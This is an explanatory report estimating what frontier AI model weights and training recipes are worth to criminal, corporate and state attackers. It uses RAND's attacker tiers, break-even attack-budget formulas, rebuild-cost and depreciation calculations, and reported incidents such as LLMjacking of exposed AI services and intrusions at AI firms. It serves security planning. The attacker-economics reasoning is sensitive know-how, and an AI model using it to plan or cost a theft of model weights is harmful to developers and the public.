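# What frontier AI models and training secrets are worth to attackers, and how much attackers would spend to get them

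## What is being valued, and what an attack budget is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models, and each has things that outsiders want but cannot buy. The most obvious is the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers. The companies also have the methods that produced the model and the machines that run it. Developers need to estimate what these assets are worth to a thief before deciding how much to spend on guarding them, and so do governments that regard the models as strategic goods. There is no market price, because nobody has publicly confirmed the sale or theft of a frontier model. Every figure is therefore inferred from other evidence, and people who quote one often mean different things by "worth".

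### The assets and the people who might want them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and for a frontier model they take up terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of expensive chips, data and algorithmic improvements. Rebuilding them would require all of that again, but a thief who copied them would need only the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which might be inferred from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, meaning running the model to get answers. The report gives $78 million as the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, and puts inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Prices have changed since then, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so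 much less than training one.

A training recipe is knowledge, and it need not sit in any one file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, define their subject as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. That covers ways of building and training a model, cheap techniques that raise its abilities after training, and methods that make the finished model run faster or answer better. It leaves out raw data and the weights. Some recipes fill tens of thousands of lines of code, and others fit into a few sentences of ordinary conversation. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares the sizes: one kilobyte of text for a damaging share of a month's secrets, against two terabytes for the weights. (He calls this a difference of about a million times.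 It is nearer two billion.)

Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they don't improve. A training recipe has to be used to train a model before it is of any use, and it then improves every model its holder trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained it before publication would have had no product to run, but its advantage would have compounded with each new generation of models. The two assets overlap because a thief can infer some of a developer's methods from the weights, so adding their separate values counts part of the theft twice.

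Compute access, the use of AI chips or of a paid model service, differs from both in that the thief learns no secret. Criminals already steal it, and security researchers call the practice LLMjacking. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from visitors looking for a model they could use. One group tried to use the decoy to plan further break-ins, and the owner of a real service would have paid for that use. Stolen access is worth roughly what the thief would otherwise have spent on it, and only until the owner notices. Compute access also affects the value of stolen weights, because a thief can't run a frontier model without chips.

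The likely attackers fall into three groups. Criminals want something they can sell, ransom or otherwise use to make money. Rival firms want to save years of work and the cost of research. States want capabilities for their armed forces, intelligence services and industries, and may also want to erase another country's lead. The groups overlap, especially where a government owns or directs the firms. An employee who steals secrets may be working for any of them, or may not be working for anyone yet.

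### Four sums that people confuse

The cost of making an asset includes chips, salaries, data and failed experiments. That cost is a poor guide to what the asset is worth to a thief who could never have made it, and it is more than the asset is worth to a thief who could now make it for less.

The value of model weights or training secrets to their developer depends on how few others have them. A thief who copies them leaves the developer's copy intact, so the developer loses only what the thief's use takes away. That loss has no fixed ratio to the thief's gain. A state that quietly ran stolen weights inside its own ministries might gain a great deal and cost the developer almost nothing in sales, while a vandal who published the same weights might do the developer serious damage and gain nothing.

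The value of a stolen recipe or stolen weights depends on what the thief already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe is valuable only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them might sell it to someone better equipped. Using stolen weights requires fewer resources, so their value varies less from thief to thief.

That thief would spend even less, because the attempt may fail and may bring punishment. This amount, the most an attacker would rationally spend on the operation, is the attack budget.

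It is easy to confuse the different sums involved in valuing model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end-product of a laboratory's entire investment and warns that their theft could imperil the developer's business and erase potentially years of a country's technological advantage. The investment is a cost, the business is the owner's value, and the national advantage is something the thief's country might gain and the developer's might lose. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish how much anyone would pay for a break-in.

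### When an attack pays

On average, an attack pays when the expected gain is larger than the cost of mounting it plus the expected penalty:

p × V > C + q × L

Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds and V is what the asset is worth to this particular attacker if it does. C is the marginal cost, the extra money that this one operation takes. The chance of being caught is q, and L is the loss that follows. Moving the penalty to the other side gives the largest C at which the attacker does not expect to lose:

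break-even budget = p × V − q × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of weights is worth $100 million to a rival firm, that an operation has a 20% chance of getting them, and that the firm runs a 30% risk of exposure that would cost it $20 million. The expected gain is $20 million and the expected penalty is $6 million, so the break-even budget is $14 million, about a seventh of the weights' value to the firm.

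V must be net of whatever the thief still has to spend on chips and staff to use the asset. Otherwise, a thief who cannot run the model will seem to gain as much as one who can. The probability q applies to both successful and failed thefts, because either can lead to exposure. For a state, L may be sanctions or the loss of a hidden foothold that took years to build, rather than a fine or a prison term, and these losses are hard to value in money. The rule also assumes that the attacker cares only about average outcomes. A small gang that one failure would bankrupt should spend well below the break-even amount, while a government running dozens of operations can spend close to it.

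C causes the most trouble in practice. RAND describes a common method of judging an attack by the price of its parts, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. RAND adds that for a state that already maintains such tools and reuses them many times, the marginal cost of one more operation is much lower than the full cost of building the capability. An analyst who puts the full cost into the formula will wrongly conclude that many attacks are not worth the money to that attacker.

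The chance of success also rises with spending, so the break-even figure is a ceiling on what an attacker would spend, not a forecast. Suppose the rival firm's exposure is the same at every level of spending. If $2 million buys a 10% chance of success, the firm expects to gain $2 million. If $10 million buys the 20% chance, it expects to gain $4 million. If $30 million buys only a 25% chance, it expects to lose $11 million. Of the three, the firm should choose the $10 million operation, and it has no reason to spend the other $4 million that the break-even figure would allow.

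### RAND's five tiers

Discussions of what attackers can afford nearly always use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged, sorts attack operations into five operational capacity tiers, OC1 to OC5. Each tier covers operations roughly as capable as, or less capable than, those of a team with a given size, budget and amount of time.

| Tier | RAND's name for it | Staff | Duration | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with |
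|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
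| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The tiers define attackers' capacity, not what anybody would be willing to pay for a model, so the $1 billion in the bottom row is the size of the largest operations a few states could mount. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and the steps are uneven. The budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so an operation costing $80 million fits neither description.

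The budgets also make more sense as marginal costs than as full costs. OC4 allows $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 per person. That is little if it must cover specialists' pay and all other costs, but more plausible if a state already pays for much of the team and its tools. The OC3 budget is misleading for insiders, who have much less money than a crime syndicate. RAND places them in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment. In the rule's terms, an insider has a low C, a high p and a great deal to lose.

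RAND accounts for willingness in one place, where its experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack technique was for each tier of attacker. The experts were asked to consider whether the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks, but they did not put a sum of money on that judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise do not quantify the impact of stealing any particular recipe.

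RAND wrote that the top cyber-capable nations *can* run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Dean's table lists over 100 such operations as "executed per year globally", which turns a claim about capacity into one about what happens. Dean also adds a probability, which is useful for budgeting. He defines a given level of weight security as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching tier in under two months, which leaves the attacker a p of 5%. If we ignore the risk of being caught, a $1 million OC3 operation against such a defence breaks even only when the weights are worth $20 million to the thief. The break-even value is $200 million for a full OC4 budget and $20 billion for a full OC5 budget. The 5% is Dean's definition and not a measurement of any company's security, but the calculation shows how large V must be before a large budget is rational.

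### What is publicly known of thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though there had been other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND counted at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak had a known buyer, so they don't show what an attacker would pay for weights.

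More has been reported since December 2025, but the record is not much clearer. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and about their defences. The French version of Alper's Reuters story on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases of stolen weights are known. That wording is looser than "none confirmed" and may include the leaks. The companies did not immediately comment. Full answers, if they became public, would give outsiders their first count of attempts and some basis for estimating p.

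The nearest thing to a weight theft came in October at Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for other businesses but does not build frontier models. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, intruders got into customer accounts early that month and in some cases reached datasets and partially created AI models. A second intrusion on 24 October exposed tens of thousands of files. Access to the models does not show that the intruders copied them, and unfinished customer models are far from being frontier systems.

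Training recipes may also be at risk from spying. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, so it is hard to say whether a state or a rival firm would have benefited. A recorder can capture a recipe that fits into a few sentences, though not terabytes of data. Staff had been warning for years that outsiders could get OpenAI's technical secrets fairly easily.

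American complaints about Chinese copying are mostly about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and doesn't involve stealing weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted from American models".

The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence against theft by a state than by a criminal gang. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had stolen frontier weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. A criminal gang could not keep it secret for long, because it would have to show somebody that it had the weights in order to sell them or demand a ransom.

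## The cost of rebuilding a stolen model

A simple first estimate of what stolen weights are worth is the cost of training the model again, called the replacement cost. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to models extracted from mobile apps, including some that recognised faces and bank cards. It counted the licence fees and research spending that a thief would save, and concluded that the saving could reach millions of dollars. For a frontier model the saving is hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and seemingly minor technical assumptions can change the estimate severalfold.

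### From operations to dollars

Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, and two steps turn that number into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this calculation, which they wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing AI developers use:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilisation × 3,600)

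cost = chip-hours × price of a chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Nvidia's H100, the chip most published estimates use as their unit, can do 989 trillion in the number format those estimates assume for training. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

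Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is a good example because Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose each chip delivers 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 35% of the H100's peak.

- 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second = 1.43 × 10¹² chip-seconds
- 1.43 × 10¹² ÷ 3,600 = 397 million chip-hours
- 397 million × $2 = $794 million

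Rebuilding the model takes about 400 million chip-hours and costs about $0.8 billion. Finishing in 90 days would require about 184,000 chips running continuously.

Utilisation is the input most open to dispute. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and the example uses the top of that range. They assume only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and the chips spend much of their time generating its attempts. At 15%, training Grok 4 would take 936 million chip-hours and cost $1.9 billion. Denain and Wu's figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. A builder limited to such chips therefore pays for more hours to do the same work.

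Epoch AI's own cost estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million for 246 million H100-hours, well below $800 million. Epoch took what xAI had disclosed about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and scaled it up by its best guess at how much more computing Grok 4 used, instead of working back from the FLOP count. If both the FLOP figure and the chip-hours are right, each chip delivered about 565 trillion operations a second, or 57% of peak, which is high. xAI may have run its machines unusually well, or done some of the work in a less precise number format, for which the chips have a higher peak. One of the estimates may also be wrong, and Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. An analyst can defend either $490 million or $800 million.

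When nobody outside the company knows the FLOP, analysts can also estimate a training run's cost from the number of chips and how long they ran. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives nearly $1.2 billion. The true uncertainty is narrower, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. It is still wide, even though analysts could study the cluster in satellite images.

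### What a chip-hour costs

Two dollars an hour was a fair price to rent an H100 in 2025 but is too low for late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing, puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026 the transaction price had reached $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Separate figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show a roughly similar increase, with H100 rents up 35% since January.

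The table gives the cost of Grok 4's final run at each price, for the three counts of chip-hours above.

| Price of an H100-hour | 246 million hours (Epoch AI's estimate) | 397 million hours (35% utilisation) | 936 million hours (15% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | $0.42 billion | $0.67 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $2.00 (the worked example) | $0.49 billion | $0.79 billion | $1.9 billion |
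| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | $0.58 billion | $0.93 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $0.67 billion | $1.09 billion | $2.6 billion |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $0.87 billion | $1.40 billion | $3.3 billion |

The bottom row deserves the least weight because large customers negotiate in private, and SemiAnalysis points out that advertised rates may not be what anyone pays. The cost of rebuilding depends on the chip price on the day the thief would otherwise have started to build. At $2.74 an hour, repeating a run that its developer paid for at $1.70 costs about 60% more than the original run, unless better methods have since cut the FLOP required, as they tend to do every year.

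Multiplying GPU hours by a market price also assumes that enough GPUs are available to rent. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s, and half the providers it asked had none left. A newcomer looking for 184,000 would have driven up the price or had to wait. The AI companies avoid this problem by signing for very large clusters four or five years ahead, which commits them to spending far more than the price of one run.

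Renting and owning chips can cost a builder about the same, provided it has other uses for the chips it owns. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million by either method. For owned chips, it spread the purchase price over the time until newer hardware makes them obsolete, counted the portion covering the training run, and added electricity. The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or at most about an eighth of the total.

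A builder with no chips has to buy whole machines, even if it needs them for only three months. If chips last six years, a three-month run uses up one twenty-fourth of their life, so the purchase price is 24 times the chip cost attributed to the run. The builder can sell the chips or rent them out afterwards, so the purchase price is a good measure of the cash it must raise but overstates what it would save by stealing the model.

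### The research before the final run

All the figures so far are for the final training run, which produces the model people use. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 computing bill using reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. About $1.8 billion went on running models for users and $3 billion on training. OpenAI's accounts showed another $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch guessed that the period was two years and so counted $2 billion, bringing research and development to about $5 billion. Final runs of the models OpenAI released account for about a tenth of that. These numbers are approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

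Final training runs were also a minority of computing costs at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish those costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Using the estimated cost of the models each company released, Denain and Wu put final runs at 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, one of which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. If xAI spent in the same proportions as OpenAI, a final run of $490 million to $800 million would imply roughly $5 billion to $8 billion of research computing. Only part of that would belong to the cost of Grok 4, because later models use the results of the same experiments.

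Spending figures for 2026 are good for whole companies but poor for individual models, because outsiders cannot confidently divide company totals among models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, after subtracting the cost of serving customers and a generous allowance for free users. Anthropic runs its computing as one pool and does not disclose the split. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according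 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and some of that will also go to serving users.

The alternative is to project the cost of a single run. Epoch AI (2026) finds that training costs have been rising 3.5 times a year, which would take Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025 to about $1.7 billion a year later. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive known run at each date from Epoch's data and finds only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a rise of more than fortyfold. The known rise may be smaller because developers are training expensive models whose costs outsiders can't estimate. The latest model also doesn't always have the biggest run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* treats GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's habit of using about 100 times more computing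 for each generation. The $1.7 billion is a reasonable but uncertain guess for a 2026 model.

Stanford University's AI Index estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, the same figure RAND used, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to Smart AI Trends (2026). These older figures are now useful mainly for showing how much costs have changed.

Staff and data add to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that hardware accounted for 47% to 67% of the total development cost of models including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, counting staff and experiments. The rest went to researchers' pay and other expenses. Those shares date from 2024, before the largest increases in computing budgets, so they are a weak guide to a 2026 model. The chip-hour formula leaves out data, although a developer may have to license text or pay people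 to write and check examples.

The split between the final run and the research before it also gives a rough value for the two main things a thief might take. Stolen weights save a capable thief the final run, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on the final runs of all its released models. A full set of training recipes saves the thief experiments, and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion that year on experiments and other research computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly warn that leaked recipes could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. But $4.5 billion is too high a value for the recipes, because some of it paid for work that led nowhere, and competitors learn some of the successful methods without theft, from papers, gossip and former employees.

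### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. Outside analysts have estimated that the company spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The two figures measure different things, so both can be right, though people have used the first to argue that frontier models are cheap to copy and the second to argue that DeepSeek misled everyone.

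The $5.6 million is a chip-hour calculation like the one for Grok 4, based on 2.8 million hours at $2 each. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports the scale of this figure with an independent estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip and $2 an hour, that comes to 3.2 million chip-hours and $6.3 million. The $1.6 billion, by contrast, is the price of buying a whole fleet of machines, which DeepSeek could use for years to run experiments, train other models and serve users.

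Rebuilding V3 would have cost another company an amount between the two, and much nearer the lower one. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing in total, including the $5.6 million final run. This is a crude way to allocate the cost, and it leaves out staff. A company without chips would also have had to find somewhere to run the work. None of these sums is what the weights were worth to a thief, because DeepSeek let anyone download them free.

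### Whose cost counts

For an attacker that could build the model itself, replacement cost is an upper bound on what a stolen copy is worth. A firm able to train an equivalent for $800 million should not value the copy at more than that, even if it expects to earn $5 billion from the model, because it could earn the $5 billion anyway by training its own. In practice the copy is worth less, because using it carries legal risk and the firm's engineers don't learn what they would have learned by building the model.

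The limit on what a stolen model is worth to an attacker has to be the attacker's own cost of building a comparable one, which is usually lower than what the developer spent. Epoch AI gives two examples of how much easier it is to come second. A small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. Followers still have to run experiments, though. If they could skip them, final training runs would take up most of their research computing, but at MiniMax and Z.ai they take up less than a quarter.

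Replacement cost is a poor guide to what a stolen model is worth to an attacker who could not have built it. Ten criminals who could never raise $800 million do not save that sum by stealing the weights, and they may get far less for them. For a government short of chips, replacement cost may instead be too low. Epoch AI expects export controls and weak domestic chip production to hold Chinese developers back for the next two or three years, although they may smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services. A chip-hour is worth more than its market price to a government in that position, because it can't buy as many as it wants at that price. Stolen weights might then be worth more to it than the $800 million that the formula gives, provided it has the much smaller number of chips needed to run the model.

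Even a capable thief saves only what it would otherwise have spent. In the study by Sun and colleagues, an app developer could buy a licence for a face-recognition model from a specialist supplier. A developer that stole the model instead would have saved only the licence fee, however many years the supplier had spent on research.

The same correction applies to a frontier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that a rival firm would have built the model for $800 million, and that the firm would spend $20 million adapting stolen weights to its own systems. The expected saving is 40% of $800 million, minus the $20 million, or $300 million. In the other 60% of cases, the model would not have been worth $800 million to the firm, and it would have used something else, perhaps a free model. A stolen copy is still worth something to the firm in those cases, though less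 than $800 million, so the copy's value is between $300 million and $780 million. To narrow that range, an analyst needs to know what the firm would have used instead and how much worse it would have been.

Rebuilding also takes time, which the chip-hour formula leaves out. Epoch AI observes that even a company that knew a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. If the company lost $50 million in profit for each month without the model, the wait would cost it $150 million, and the most a stolen copy could be worth to it would rise from $800 million to $950 million.

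## How fast a stolen model loses value

Rebuilding Grok 4 would have cost $0.8 billion on the day of its release. A stolen model is worth less every month after release because developers find more efficient methods, which make an equally capable model cheaper to build. It also loses value as other companies release comparable open-weight models, since attackers have little reason to steal a model when they can download the weights of a similar one for free.

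### Cheaper to build

If an equally capable model becomes r times cheaper to build each year, the formula for depreciation is:

rebuild cost after t years = cost at release ÷ rᵗ

The best-documented value of r is about 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months, a finding from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses 4 because he counts cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Both values rest on data from before 2025, and progress may have sped up since, so the table also includes two faster rates, 6 and 16, as assumptions.

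| Age of the model | 3 times a year | 4 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 3 months | $610 million | $570 million | $510 million | $400 million |
| 6 months | $460 million | $400 million | $330 million | $200 million |
| 1 year | $270 million | $200 million | $130 million | $50 million |
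| 2 years | $89 million | $50 million | $22 million | $3 million |

Rising chip prices can cancel part of the fall in training costs. A run of 397 million chip-hours would have cost $675 million at the chip price of October 2025. A year later, with methods three times more efficient but more expensive chips, it would have cost $363 million. That is a fall of 46%, compared with 67% if the chip price had stayed the same.

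Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough check on r. For some models, it lists both the estimated training FLOP and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth of that and scored higher, so r was at least 2.8 over that period.

The compute gap is much larger for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, six and a half months after Grok 4, scored 148.2 to Grok 4's 147.4. It took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 of the estimate for Grok 4. At 35% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour, its final training run would have cost about $9 million.

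The 86-fold gap overstates how much more efficient methods became in six months. Epoch AI labels its FLOP figure for Grok 4 speculative and considers the model probably inefficient for its size. Only a month after Grok 4's release, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its score with about an eighth of the computing, though that estimate is also speculative. Moonshot may have saved computing by distillation, since Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's answers, and the $9 million figure leaves out all its research. Even so, a skilled developer that wanted only Grok 4's level of ability could have had it for much less than the $0.8 billion cost of repeating xAI's run, so every figure in the table is probably too high for such an attacker.

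### How soon free models catch up

The open-weight lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one, which customers can use only through its developer's service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far, then the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The average gap was four months.

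That test is lenient on open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher lengthens the lag to six months. Even six months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

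The lag also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking, a skill that interests criminals and states. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

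On AISI's 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably slightly understate their abilities.

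The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was no closer to the frontier by October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The newest measurement, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers general ability. On 3 December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Nearly all of these results fit a range of three to seven months.

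A leading model usually loses first place to another closed model much sooner than an open-weight model matches it. On Epoch AI's scores, the lead changed at least five times between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so the average leader lasted about a month. The margins were often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top as a record. Losing first place reduces a stolen model's value less than the release of an open-weight equivalent does, because the new leader's weights are also secret.

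The lag could easily change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and American developers make distillation harder. Companies may also stop publishing their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and Meta has wavered, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If nobody published strong models, a thief would have no free alternative to wait for.

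### Pricing the months of lead

The second way to value a stolen model is to price the time it saves:

value = months until the thief would have had an equal model anyway × value of each month

The rival firm that loses $50 million in profit for every month without the model could wait four months for an open-weight model instead of training its own. Waiting would cost it $200 million in profit, so it should pay no more than that for a copy stolen on release day, rather than $950 million. If it gets the copy two months after release, the limit is $100 million. Time spent getting the model to run also shortens the lead.

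If open-weight models lag by four months and a training run takes three, building a model for $800 million saves one month of waiting, which makes sense only if a month is worth more than $800 million to the firm. With a six-month lag, building saves three months and makes sense if each month is worth more than about $267 million. The rebuild cost is therefore the better measure for an attacker that can build and either expects no comparable open-weight model for a long time or values each month at hundreds of millions of dollars. For everyone else, including criminals who could never have trained the model, the value of the lead is the better measure. When both methods apply, the lower figure is the limit, and adding them would count the same benefit twice.

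A company can estimate how much profit it would lose if its lead shrank by a month, but a month of national advantage has no agreed value. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. None seemed to have a clear answer. An analyst can still work out an upper limit from what a state would pay. If a state would not pay more than $200 million for a four-month lead, it values that lead at an average of at most $50 million a month.

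### What keeps its value longer

An unreleased model gives the thief a longer lead than the public measurements suggest. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public test results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after the release. A thief who copies it on the first day of internal use gets a lead of seven months instead of four. At $50 million a month, that lead is worth $350 million instead of $200 million. The thief could also use the model for its own research in the meantime, as the developer does.

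Dangerous capabilities keep their value because an attacker who wants to do harm needs only a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so a year later, however much better the newest models have become. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, for example, that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking, turned fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

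A stolen model remains dangerous, but the thief's advantage ends once others can download an equivalent. AISI describes the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. A theft shortens that time, and might do so by much more than the usual lag, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

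Running costs limit how long stolen weights stay useful, since an old model that needs many chips may cost more to run than a newer free one. According to Epoch AI, models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

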